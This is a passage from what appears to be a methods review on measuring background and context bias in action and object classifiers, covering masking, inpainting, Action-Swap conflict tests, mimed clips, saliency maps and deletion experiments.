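Changing the mask's colour doesn't help much. Filling it with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or random coloured noise gave ResNet-50 much the same bias as black, while blur reduced it. Retraining helps more. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half the squares during training, ResNet-50 kept its answers far better under masking. But the retrained network may behave differently from the original when the person is removed. Retraining also may not stop a network from using the mask's shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches, and it still seemed to use that shape to recognise sunglasses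 and megaliths.

### The spider and its web

In these examples, the mask makes the network lose the right answer. Masking an object can also make the network predict that object's label, as Karjauv (2026) found in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* with a photograph of a garden spider on its web.

ResNet-50 turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of numbers that describes roughly one region. Global average pooling averages the 49 lists into one, and the last layer computes the label scores from that average. Because the last layer is linear, scoring every cell separately and then averaging gives the same result:

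score of a label for the image = (score in cell 1 + … + score in cell 49) / 49

Karjauv could therefore see which label scored highest in each cell. In the original photograph, the top label was "spider web" in the cells over the web and "garden spider" in those over the spider. When Karjauv covered the spider with a mask, some of the web cells switched to "garden spider".

The obvious explanation is that the network treats a web as evidence of a spider. To test it, Karjauv removed the spider with a generative model and then put the same mask on the spider-free picture. The web cells gave these labels:

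| | No mask | Mask added |
|---|---|---|
| Spider in the photograph | "spider web" | some switch to "garden spider" |
| Spider inpainted out | "spider web" | some switch to "garden spider" |

Neither picture in the bottom row has a spider, and the web alone gives "spider web", so the mask must be causing the switch. The two masked pictures are nearly identical because the mask covers the place where they differ. The one without a spider mainly rules out a leg or shadow outside the mask as the cause.

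It is unclear why the network responds to a mask as if it were a spider. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping regions, so the edge of the mask affects the web cells next to it. Karjauv leaves open whether the cause is that the edge looks unusual, a link between the two labels in the last layer, or a disturbance in the layers that rescale the network's internal values. The mask's colour made no difference. A spider-shaped outline is probably not the cause either, since Karjauv's ImageNet masks are boxes.

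This result comes from one photograph and one network, and the label for the whole image was "garden spider" whether the spider was visible or covered. Other photographs show some sign of the same effect. Covering the object raised the share of garden spider photographs with at least one background cell labelled "garden spider" from 33.3% to 66.7%. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the share rose from 33.3% to 71.8%. Karjauv suggests that foliage and other surroundings may stand in for the hidden object, but the mask itself could produce the same figures. These two classes are also exceptions, as the average across all classes fell from 34.5% to 28.7%.

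As the spider example shows, a mask can push a network towards the missing object's label as well as confuse it. The score on masked pictures in a background-only test can therefore be too high or too low, so it isn't a safe minimum for what the background supports.

### Why grey boxes gave 0.52 and inpainting gave 0.70

These faults may explain why the Background-Only Ratio on Kinetics was 0.52 with the grey boxes of Weinzaepfel and Rogez but about 0.70 with the inpainted outlines of Chung and colleagues.

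The mask and the fill both changed between the two studies, and either could account for much of the gap of 0.18. Xiao and colleagues varied them separately on photographs of objects. Dividing their scores on covered images by the same network's score on the originals gives:

| How they covered the object | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on the larger IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.38 | 0.35 |
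| Box filled with copies of the background | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Black silhouette | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Changing only the box's fill raised the ratio by about 0.1. Replacing the black box with a black silhouette raised it by 0.11 for one network and 0.23 for the other. The silhouette leaves more background visible and also shows the object's shape, and these figures don't show how much each contributes. The sizes of the increases also don't carry over to Kinetics, which has many more labels. Still, the increases make it quite plausible that the removal method alone produced the gap.

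The network that Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained on grey-boxed videos scored much higher, which suggests that the fill was the problem. The result also suggests that the boxes left most of the useful cues in view, unless that network had learned to use the boxes themselves.

The choice of network probably matters less, since none of the designs in Chung and colleagues' main results came close to 0.52. Errors in finding people could matter too, because anyone left visible would raise the ratio. Chung and colleagues found that older segmentation models missed people in some frames, and chose a newer one that seemed to overcome this. They acknowledge that the segmentation and inpainting models limit the quality of their videos. For example, if the inpainting left a smear that moved with the person, some of the motion would survive.

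The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Testing one network on four versions of the same videos (grey boxes, inpainted boxes, grey outlines and inpainted outlines) would separate the effect of the mask from that of the fill.

### Checking the edits

A simple precaution is to repeat the test with a second inpainting method. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects from road scenes to see how a driving model's planned path changed. They used Google's Gemini for the inpainting and maintained a second pipeline built on LaMa and FLUX Fill. If the Background-Only Ratio changes a lot between two methods, it partly reflects the inpainting. Similar ratios are weaker evidence that the inpainting has no effect, because two models trained on similar photographs may both paint a racket into the gap.

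Repeating the test with another fill colour takes even less work, but similar results can be falsely reassuring. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), which hid people to see whether the background still revealed their gender expression, reports similar results with white pixels. In the spider case, changing the colour made no difference either, even though the mask had changed the labels.

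A more informative test puts a mask of the same size and fill elsewhere in the picture, leaving the person visible. The drop in accuracy then shows roughly how much the edit itself affects the classifier. Panda and colleagues' results show why the size should match. Larger masks went with larger changes in the planned path (a correlation of 0.25), and the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, against 13,932 for the next. They conclude that larger objects have more causal influence. This may well be true, since a bus in front of the car deserves more attention than a distant one, but a larger mask also means more invented pixels. The control isn't perfect, because the moved mask covers some scenery that the original left visible. Where inpainting is available, Karjauv's version avoids this problem by removing the person first, then adding the mask in the same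 place and measuring what changes.

To measure how much the outlines reveal about the activity, the tester can train a classifier on the masks alone, as white shapes on black. If it identifies the activity in new masks more often than chance, the shapes contain information about the label. For video, the tester should train it on the whole sequence of masks, since a moving outline also shows how the person moved. Boxes need the same check because their size can also be a clue. Even if the information is there, the network under test may make little use of it, since it has never trained on masks.

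People still have to check the edited images. Manalu and colleagues corrected their masks by hand and inspected the finished edits. They rejected an edit if the object was still visible, if something else in the picture still identified it, or if the repair left a substantial flaw. In one of their examples, the car was gone but the red glare of its taillights remained.

Anyone applying these rules to activities has to adapt the second one. Taken literally, it would exclude every empty tennis court, because a reviewer can easily guess what is missing. Unlike the glare, which existed only because of the car, the court was there before the players arrived. A player's shadow on the court is like the glare, and so is the splash under a missing diver. Reviewers should therefore look for signs that someone has been removed, and need not judge whether they can guess the activity.

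The tester should also set the rules for rejecting pictures before seeing the classifier's answers. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) study how a visual cue's influence spreads through a classifier's layers. They exclude pairs of pictures where the removal failed, changed much else or left conspicuous traces. Any tester could use these rules. They also exclude pairs where removing the cue hardly lowered the classifier's score, because they need cues that the classifier uses. In a background-only test, that last rule would discard many of the pictures that the classifier can recognise without the person, making the ratio too low.

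Even fair rules for discarding pictures change the sample, because crowds and close-ups are harder to edit than a lone figure on a beach. The remaining pictures will tend to have small people and a lot of background. The accuracy on original pictures, which is the denominator of the ratio, should therefore be measured on the originals of those same pictures.

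## Setting the person against the background

A background-only test measures what a classifier can do without the person, but not which cue determines its answer when the person and the background suggest different activities. Suppose two classifiers both label an empty baseball field "playing baseball", so they get the same score with the person removed. One uses the field only when it can't classify the person's action, while the other ignores people altogether. To tell them apart, a tester needs a video like Zhou and colleagues' example of someone playing the violin on a baseball field, which the classifier that ignores people will still label "playing baseball".

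A conflict test can show one activity in a scene typical of another. ImageNet-9 swaps backgrounds to test objects this way, and Action-Swap, part of the HAT toolkit, does the same for activities.

### How Action-Swap works

Chung and colleagues make each video in five steps:

1. Cut the person out of a video along the segmentation model's outline.
2. Choose an activity class for the background.
3. Pick a video of that class at random.
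4. Remove the people from that video by inpainting.
5. Paste the cut-out person into it.

There are four ways to choose the background class. A "random" swap uses any other class, and a "same" swap uses the person's own class. "Close" and "far" swaps depend on how similar the settings of two activities are. Averaging a scene classifier's probabilities over the validation videos of each activity gives a profile of the places where that activity happens. The distance between two activities is the sum of the absolute differences between their profiles. A close swap uses one of the five classes nearest to the person's, and a far swap uses one of the 200 most distant of the 399 other classes.

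Chung, Wu and Russakovsky kept only videos in which the person covers between 5% and 50% of every frame, which left 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics validation videos. They made three swapped versions of each. Preparing the outlines and inpainted backgrounds took 20 hours on 20 graphics processors, but other testers can skip this step because the researchers provide the finished files for Kinetics-400 and UCF101 with their code.

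Each swapped video has two labels of interest, and Action-Swap has a measure for each:

swap human accuracy = videos labelled with the person's activity / all swapped videos

swap background error = videos labelled with the background's activity / all swapped videos

### Seventy-four classifiers on swapped videos

On random swaps, the 74 models had an average swap human accuracy of 16.8% and an average swap background error of 29.5%. They gave a third label in the remaining 53.7% of cases. Random guessing would give 0.25% on either measure, so both the person and the background affect the answers, but the models chose the background's label more often than the person's.

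The table gives results for four of the models, in per cent. TSN and SlowFast appeared earlier, and TIN and CSN are two other video network designs. This CSN had extra training on a large collection of social-media videos.

| Model | Same: correct | Random: person | Random: background | Close: person | Close: background | Far: person | Far: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 60.2 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 23.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 32.7 |
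| TIN | 58.6 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 23.5 |
| SlowFast | 69.6 | 18.2 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 40.0 |
| CSN | 72.9 | 25.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 38.0 |

All four models predict the person's activity more often in close swaps than in random ones, and in close swaps TIN and CSN predict it more often than the background's activity. A scene that resembles the person's usual surroundings is also evidence for the person's activity, so these results don't show that the models rely more on the person in close swaps.

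The same-class column, where the person and the background come from the same class, provides a baseline for estimating reliance on each cue. SlowFast is right 69.6% of the time in this column. If the tester keeps the person and changes the background to a random class, SlowFast predicts the person's activity only 18.2% of the time, a fall of 51 points. If the tester keeps the background and changes the person, it predicts the background's activity 33.6% of the time, a fall of 36 points. SlowFast therefore relies heavily on both, but more on the background. For TIN the falls are nearly even, at 40 and 38 points. Chung and colleagues are right that all 74 models lean towards the background, but some lean only slightly.

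The person also influences the prediction more than the background-only test suggests. The same SlowFast network predicts the activity associated with the background in 56.1% of videos with nobody in them, but in only 33.6% of videos where someone is doing a different activity. The two figures come from different selections of videos, so the size of the gap is approximate, but it would presumably be much smaller if the network ignored people.

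Testers should report both human accuracy and background error, because they don't always move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues write that a fall in background error coincides with a rise in human accuracy. But Chung and colleagues found that extra training on social-media videos raised both for one CSN: its swap human accuracy rose from 19.5% to 25.3%, and its background error from 30.8% to 32.1%. They suspect that the training made the network better at recognising image features in general, whether of the scene or of the person. They also found that adding a "non-local" module, which lets a network relate distant parts of a video, lowered the background error of every model they tested it on. But for a design called I3D, two of the three versions of the module also lowered human accuracy.

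### CLIP, SigLIP2 and InternVL3

Zhou and colleagues ran random swaps on newer kinds of model. They compared SlowOnly, a video classifier derived from SlowFast, with CLIP and the similar SigLIP2. CLIP and SigLIP2 can take only one image, so they got the middle frame of each video and the 400 Kinetics labels as text. The results, in per cent, were:

| All 400 labels | Person's activity | Background's activity | Any other label |
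|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 11.71 | 26.24 | 62.05 |
| CLIP | 4.32 | 15.07 | 80.61 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.06 | 20.01 | 75.93 |

InternVL3 takes several frames of video and answers questions in words. To test it, Zhou and colleagues asked what action was being performed and offered five labels: the person's activity, the background's and three random others. They gave the other models the same five choices:

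| Five choices | Person's activity | Background's activity | The three others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 35.81 | 55.41 | 8.78 |
| CLIP | 29.25 | 53.66 | 17.09 |
| SigLIP2 | 25.46 | 58.91 | 15.63 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.29 | 48.84 | 10.87 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.73 | 48.39 | 5.88 |

Scores from the two formats aren't comparable, because random guessing is correct 0.25% of the time in the all-class format and 20% of the time with five choices. SlowOnly's swap human accuracy tripled in the five-choice format, although the network hadn't changed.

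Comparing a five-choice score with the 20% expected from guessing can also mislead. SigLIP2 chose the person's activity 25.46% of the time, the background's activity most of the time, and each of the three unrelated labels about 5% of the time. It therefore chose the person's activity nearly five times as often as an unrelated one, so the pasted figure clearly influences its answers.

Shortening the list from 400 labels to five also shifts the models' answers towards the person's activity. Among videos where SlowOnly chose either the person's activity or the background's, it chose the person's in 31% with 400 labels and 39% with five. For CLIP, the figures are 22% and 35%. With 400 labels, a model can pick a third activity that resembles what the person is doing, such as another kind of dance. A list of five leaves out most of these similar activities, which probably helps the person's label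 more than the background's.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models like InternVL3 are less biased towards the background than the others. This is true on the five-choice results, but part of the advantage over CLIP and SigLIP2 may come from seeing more than one frame. When the researchers gave InternVL3 more frames, its human accuracy rose and its background error fell. Increasing the model's size from 8 to 78 billion parameters raised human accuracy by more than 5 points, but background error stayed at about 48%.

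The background's pull varies enormously by class. With all 400 labels available, CLIP's background error was highest for these backgrounds:

| Background | Background's activity | Person's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting weather forecast | 89.09% | 3.64% |
| Decorating the Christmas tree | 75.38% | 4.62% |
| Cutting pineapple | 70.37% | 0% |
| Ice skating | 69.39% | 0% |
| Cleaning toilet | 68.09% | 0% |

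These percentages come from few videos. The figures for the weather forecast, for example, match 49 and 2 videos out of 55. But the differences between classes are far too large to be noise, since backgrounds from "dancing ballet", "playing clarinet" and "washing feet" had an error of exactly zero.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how distinctive the scenes are. A weather map rarely appears behind any other activity, while people play the clarinet in all sorts of places. That explanation makes sense for the rooms, but HAT treats held objects as background, so the clarinet should still be in the video. Perhaps the inpainting damaged it or the pasted person covered it. CLIP may also seldom predict "playing clarinet" for any video, in which case the zero would not be evidence about backgrounds. The class's accuracy on unedited videos would help to check this.

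### Mimed activities

Mimes provide a test that needs no editing, because they perform an activity without its usual objects or scene. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics activities, such as archery, bowling and playing the violin. They searched in several languages for words like "miming" followed by an activity, or "invisible" followed by an object, then watched hours of video to find more clips. They dropped classes with too few clips and made sure that a person could recognise the remaining activities.

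Most of the clips test the effect of missing context rather than conflicting context. In 584 of them, neither an object nor the scene is relevant to the activity. A few contain a conflict, such as footballers celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl, which the video network classified as "shooting goal (soccer)".

Weinzaepfel and Rogez compared this network with models that work from people's poses. Some of the pose models get only the estimated positions of the joints. Another, SIP-Net, uses the internal features of a pose detector, before the detector has turned them into joint positions. All of them trained on ordinary Kinetics videos and chose from the full 400 labels. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

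| Model | Kinetics | Mimed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video network | 74.5 | 8.6 |
| SIP-Net | 32.8 | 14.2 |
| Joint positions from the detector OpenPose | 30.7 | 12.6 |
| Joint positions in 2D, from SIP-Net's detector | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Joint positions in 3D, from SIP-Net's detector | 10.6 | 5.8 |

The video network is more than twice as accurate as SIP-Net on Kinetics but does worse on mimes. A version given only optical flow, which contains no colours or textures, scored 11.8% on the mimes. But pose models that use joint positions from SIP-Net's detector do poorly on both kinds of video, because the estimated positions are noisy.

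Context matters a great deal to the video network even within the mimed clips. Its accuracy was 4.5% on the 584 clips without a relevant object or scene. Across all the mimed clips, counted equally, it was 8.4%, which implies about 26% on the 129 clips with a relevant object or scene. SIP-Net's accuracy differed much less, from about 13% without a relevant object or scene to about 22% with one.

The results also depended on object size. In classes with a large object, such as archery, the video network scored 6.7% and SIP-Net 17.5%. In classes with a small object or none, such as brushing teeth, the video network did better, scoring 11.2% to SIP-Net's 9.0%. Weinzaepfel and Rogez suggest that a toothbrush is too small to help much in training, so the network learns to use the face and hands instead, which are still visible when someone mimes.

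Missing context doesn't explain all of the low scores. Mime artists exaggerate, and SIP-Net classified only 5.4% of their clips correctly, compared with 17.8% of other people's. Some Kinetics labels, such as those for eating different foods, are also hard to tell apart without the object. Training SIP-Net on only the 50 mimed classes, which also shortened its list of possible answers, raised its accuracy from 14.2% to 25.1%. Shortening the list had an even larger effect in Zhou and colleagues' results, where SlowOnly scored 6.31% on the mimed clips with all the labels and 57.64% with five choices.

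Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, control the context more tightly. They recorded two actors' movements with motion capture and used them to animate a 3D character in 86 mimed performances. They could then put exactly the same movement on a blank background, a matching one (a basketball court for a basketball shot) or a mismatched one (a living room). They tested people and several vision-language models with four choices, where guessing gives 25%, and with free answers. These are the scores, in per cent, of the people and of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did best on the blank background:

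| | Answer format | Matching | Blank | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Four choices | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| People | Free answer | 89.2 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Four choices | 68.6 | 52.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Free answer | 51.2 | 19.8 | 12.8 |

The background made almost no difference to people. The blank version also separates the effect of losing a helpful background from that of adding a misleading one, which Action-Swap's two measures alone can't do. With four choices, Gemini lost 16 points when the helpful background was removed and another 15 when a misleading one replaced it. With free answers, nearly all of the loss came from removing the helpful background. When Gemini had to describe the video before giving a free answer, irrelevant context from a mismatched background confused 24% of its predictions. For example, it identified someone climbing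 in a concert hall as conducting an orchestra.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and the character is animated, which may be harder for a model than real footage. Newer models could do much better.

### Is the pasted person still recognisable?

Action-Swap somewhat favours the background over the person, because the cut-out figure loses whatever it was holding while the objects in the other video stay in the background. For example, a coffee drinker is pasted without the mug into a kitchen that may still contain a half-cut pineapple. The pasted figure may also have rough edges, the wrong lighting or the wrong size for the scene.

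SlowFast scored 78.1% on the original Kinetics videos, 69.6% on same-class swaps and 18.2% on random swaps. It is fairer to compare the random-swap score with the same-class score than with the original one, because all the swaps have the same pasting faults. Pasting seems to lower SlowFast's score by less than 9 points, although the selection of videos also differs between the originals and the same-class swaps.

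But a high score on same-class swaps doesn't prove that a model can recognise the cut-out figure, because it could also get the right answer from the background. Scores on the figure alone are more informative, and these were around 20%, only slightly above the 16.8% on random swaps. Apparently, a conflicting background reduces accuracy only a little. The models follow the background largely because they recognise so little from the figure, and much less because the background overrides a person they would otherwise have recognised.

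People get much more from such figures than networks do. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) pasted people from Kinetics videos onto photographs of places, generated pictures and patterns of wavy stripes. They asked three online workers per video whether the moving parts showed the labelled action, and a majority said yes for 85.19% of the videos. Two video networks, TSM and Swin-T, scored 37.39% and 41.74% on these videos, down from 71.13% and 73.95% on the originals. The workers had an easier task because they only had to confirm a label, while the networks had to choose one of 400. Even so, most of the cut-outs still contain enough information to recognise the activity.

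The networks did about twice as well here as on Action-Swap's random swaps, probably because the new backgrounds don't come from videos of other Kinetics activities and so contain fewer cues for a competing label. Li and colleagues also tested both networks on ARAS, a collection of real videos of activities in rare scenes, and the networks scored 57.86% and 60.17%. The people in these videos weren't cut out, so they kept their objects and natural edges. The scores suggest that pasted videos exaggerate how badly a network does in an unusual place, though the activities in ARAS may also be easier.

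A network that labels a swapped video correctly may be relying on the person's appearance rather than their movement. The cut-out includes clothing, for example, and a swimsuit suggests swimming. Li and colleagues tested for such cues by repeating a single frame of each swapped video, so that nothing moved. TSM still got 17.22% of the Kinetics videos right. On UCF101 it got 4.21% of the frozen videos right, compared with 25.60% of the moving ones, so the person's appearance alone was much less useful there.

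### Preference is not reliance

A more basic objection to conflict tests comes from research on shape and texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others used a neural network to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, producing images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks recognise objects in ordinary photographs by their texture.

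Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue a network prefers when cues conflict isn't necessarily the one it relies on in normal pictures. The network may prefer a cue because it is more prominent in the picture where they conflict. It may also depend heavily on a cue it usually doesn't follow when cues conflict.

They also found three faults in the 2019 test. The "texture" also included colours and bits of outline. It covered the whole picture, including the area around the object, so each picture contained more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

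Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in normal photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, calculated in the same way as the Background-Only Ratio.

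| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the images lost their texture, but only 28% when they lost local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Modern training considerably reduced the dependence on local shape, and CLIP's results were close to those of people.

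The conceptual point is right, but the comparison between shape and texture is less reliable. In the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the texture score considerably. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges. Some of the fall to 28% may be due to those edges.

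Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add two objections that apply directly to activities. First, reporting only the balance between two cues hides how well a model recognises either. A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Second, a short list of allowed answers can hide a network's first choice. If its top answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, it is scored as having recognised a cat. On the 2019 pictures, convolutional networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% when they could use all their labels, compared with 20% and 30% with the restricted list. SlowOnly's results changed in the same direction when Zhou and colleagues cut its list to five.

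Action-Swap also has the flaw of giving one cue more of the picture, because the background usually fills more than half of the frame. Tests that remove one cue at a time offer a check on its results. In HAT, such tests agree with the swaps, since removing the background lowered accuracy more than removing the person did. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez used grey boxes, removing the person lowered accuracy more, though their boxes also left some context visible around the people.

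## Finding which remaining cue carries the prediction

If a classifier still labels a picture "parasailing" after the rider is removed, something else in the picture must support the label. It could be the canopy, the sea, a tow boat or a photographer's watermark, and a background-only test doesn't show which. The quickest way to look for the cue is with a heat map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it contributes to a label's score.

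### Grad-CAM, LIME and the wolf in the snow

Grad-CAM makes its map from a late layer of a convolutional network, such as the grid of cells in Karjauv's spider experiment. For each channel, meaning each position in the cells' lists of numbers, Grad-CAM measures how much the label's score would rise if the channel's values rose slightly, averaged over the grid. This average is the channel's weight, and

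heat in a cell = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. On the last layer of ResNet-50, this gives nearly the same map as Karjauv's cell-by-cell scores, so high values over the web may likewise come from something next to it.

LIME works without access to the network's internals. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, covers random selections of them and records the label's probability each time. It then fits a linear model with one weight per patch, and the patches with the largest weights form the explanation. Because LIME covers parts of the picture, it has the same problems as other masking methods.

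In the best-known example, from 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and others applied LIME to a classifier that told wolves from huskies. The classifier had labelled a husky "wolf", and LIME identified patches of snow as the support for that label. But the researchers had deliberately chosen training photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't, so they knew beforehand what the map ought to show. Someone testing an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know this.

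### Can a heat map reveal an unsuspected cue?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur) to the training images of a single class. To check whether a network had learned the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

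The tests covered four methods that use gradients to estimate each pixel's effect on the classifier's score. The simplest uses the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative contributions while tracing the score back to the pixels. The tests did not include Grad-CAM or LIME.

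The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical maps, and they count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. All the images in this table contain the tag:

| | Bone age: network uses tag | Bone age: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
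| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but on the dog photographs they highlight it about as strongly when the network does not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance, and the tester still has to delete the tag and see whether the answer changes. None of the methods reliably revealed when the network relied on the background blur.

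To imitate a tester who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the spurious and normal networks' maps of clean images. They conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop, so the two kinds of network produced different maps. But a tester rarely has a normal version of the same network for comparison, and a map of a clean image can't highlight the missing tag.

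*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious signals. It also compares explanations from spurious and normal models, which measures whether the explanations contain the relevant information. This is easier to achieve than getting a person to notice that information.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious signal was 4. SmoothGrad maps made participants more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median with the maps was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about spurious signals.

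Only participants who had both a warning and a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. The user gives TCAV examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and it measures how strongly a label's score depends on that concept inside the network. TCAV therefore can't test for a concept that nobody has thought of.

### Deleting the object, the scene or both

A heat map can suggest candidates, and deleting them shows which ones matter. The tester should also delete them together. Suppose a photograph with the rider removed still has a canopy and the sea, and two imaginary networks give "parasailing" these probabilities:

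| | Canopy and sea | Canopy only | Sea only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Network B | 80% | 78% | 76% | 5% |

Network A relies mainly on the canopy. Network B can use either cue, so deleting one hardly changes its prediction. A tester who deleted only one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that B uses neither.

Fukuzawa and colleagues, in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, used masks to separate cues in zero-shot recognition, where a model has to name activities that were absent from its training. It does so by matching the video with the text of each label. They trained ViFi-CLIP, which adapts CLIP to video, on 350 Kinetics activities and tested it on the other 50. They also tested it on the mimed clips of Weinzaepfel and Rogez, which have the same 50 labels. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

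| Test videos | Unaltered | Box over the person | Only the person visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 74.42 | 61.55 | 19.33 |
| Mimed clips | 16.67 | 6.77 | 11.46 |

The same network relies more on the surroundings in Kinetics videos and more on the person in the mimed clips. The cue behind a prediction therefore depends on the video as well as the network, so a tester can't assume that the cue found for one input applies to all others.

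The 19.33% accuracy with the background masked probably understates what the person contributes, because the network had not been trained on images of people against flat colour. When the researchers masked the background in half of the training examples, this accuracy rose to 37.99%, while accuracy with the person covered barely changed.

Covering the person leaves the scene and the objects in view together. To study objects separately, Fukuzawa and colleagues used Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling things against plain backgrounds. Its 174 labels leave out the object's name, as in "Tearing [something] into two pieces", but the object can still give the answer away, since people tear paper and not much else. The researchers hid different things in half of the training examples, then tested on unaltered videos. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of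 ViFi-CLIP and the similar ActionCLIP on activities included in training:

| Hidden during training | ViFi-CLIP | ActionCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.89 | 8.67 |
| Box around the object | 11.78 | 7.86 |
| Object's surface, with its outline still visible | 12.47 | 8.84 |
| Background and object's surface, in two different colours | 13.93 | 11.34 |

Hiding the whole object lowered accuracy by about a point, but hiding it while leaving its outline visible had little or no effect. This suggests that the object's shape is more useful than its surface. Hiding the background as well did not lower accuracy, so the background probably contains few useful cues here.

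On activities absent from training, hiding the box raised ActionCLIP's accuracy from 5.80% to 6.09%. I wouldn't put much weight on differences this small when the networks trained on 16 videos per activity. These edits also changed the training videos. To find out which cue an existing network uses, a tester would apply the same masks to the test videos instead.

### A readable cue may be an unused one

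Deletion takes a new edit for every candidate cue, so it is tempting to look for the cue in the network's internal states instead. A common tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property, such as whether the picture contains sea, from those states. But a probe only shows that the information is present. Suppose the last layer contains one number for "harness" and one for "sea", and the network computes

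score for "parasailing" = 4 × harness + 0 × sea

A probe could read "sea" perfectly, but changing it would never affect the answer.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, score individual neurons by where they respond. They make a Grad-CAM map for each neuron near the end of the network, keep only its brightest area and calculate

neuron score = bright area that lies on the cue / whole bright area

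They then average this over a set of pictures. One of their tests used photographs of skin lesions, where a coloured patch appears in nearly half of the benign training pictures and none of the malignant ones. The neurons of a ResNet-18 scored between 0 and 0.8. The researchers switched off all those above 0.7 and measured accuracy on malignant lesions:

| | No patch | Patch pasted in | Accuracy lost to the patch |
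|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 57% | 37% | 20 points |
| High-scoring neurons off | 59% | 40% | 19 points |

The neurons that respond most exclusively to the patch account for almost none of its effect. Le and colleagues also found neurons with middling scores that respond to the patch in some pictures and to the lesion in others. These may account for much of the effect, but switching them off would also remove information about the lesion.

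Counting the neurons that respond to background features is also a poor guide to which cue carries the prediction. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested whether neurons' responses to small patches of crop photographs followed nameable properties such as edges and textures. They confirmed 13,164 of 48,013 neuron-property pairs (27.4%). The rate was highest (40.5%) on a sugarcane dataset where networks depended only moderately on context, and lowest (19.2%) on a cassava dataset where they depended on it heavily.

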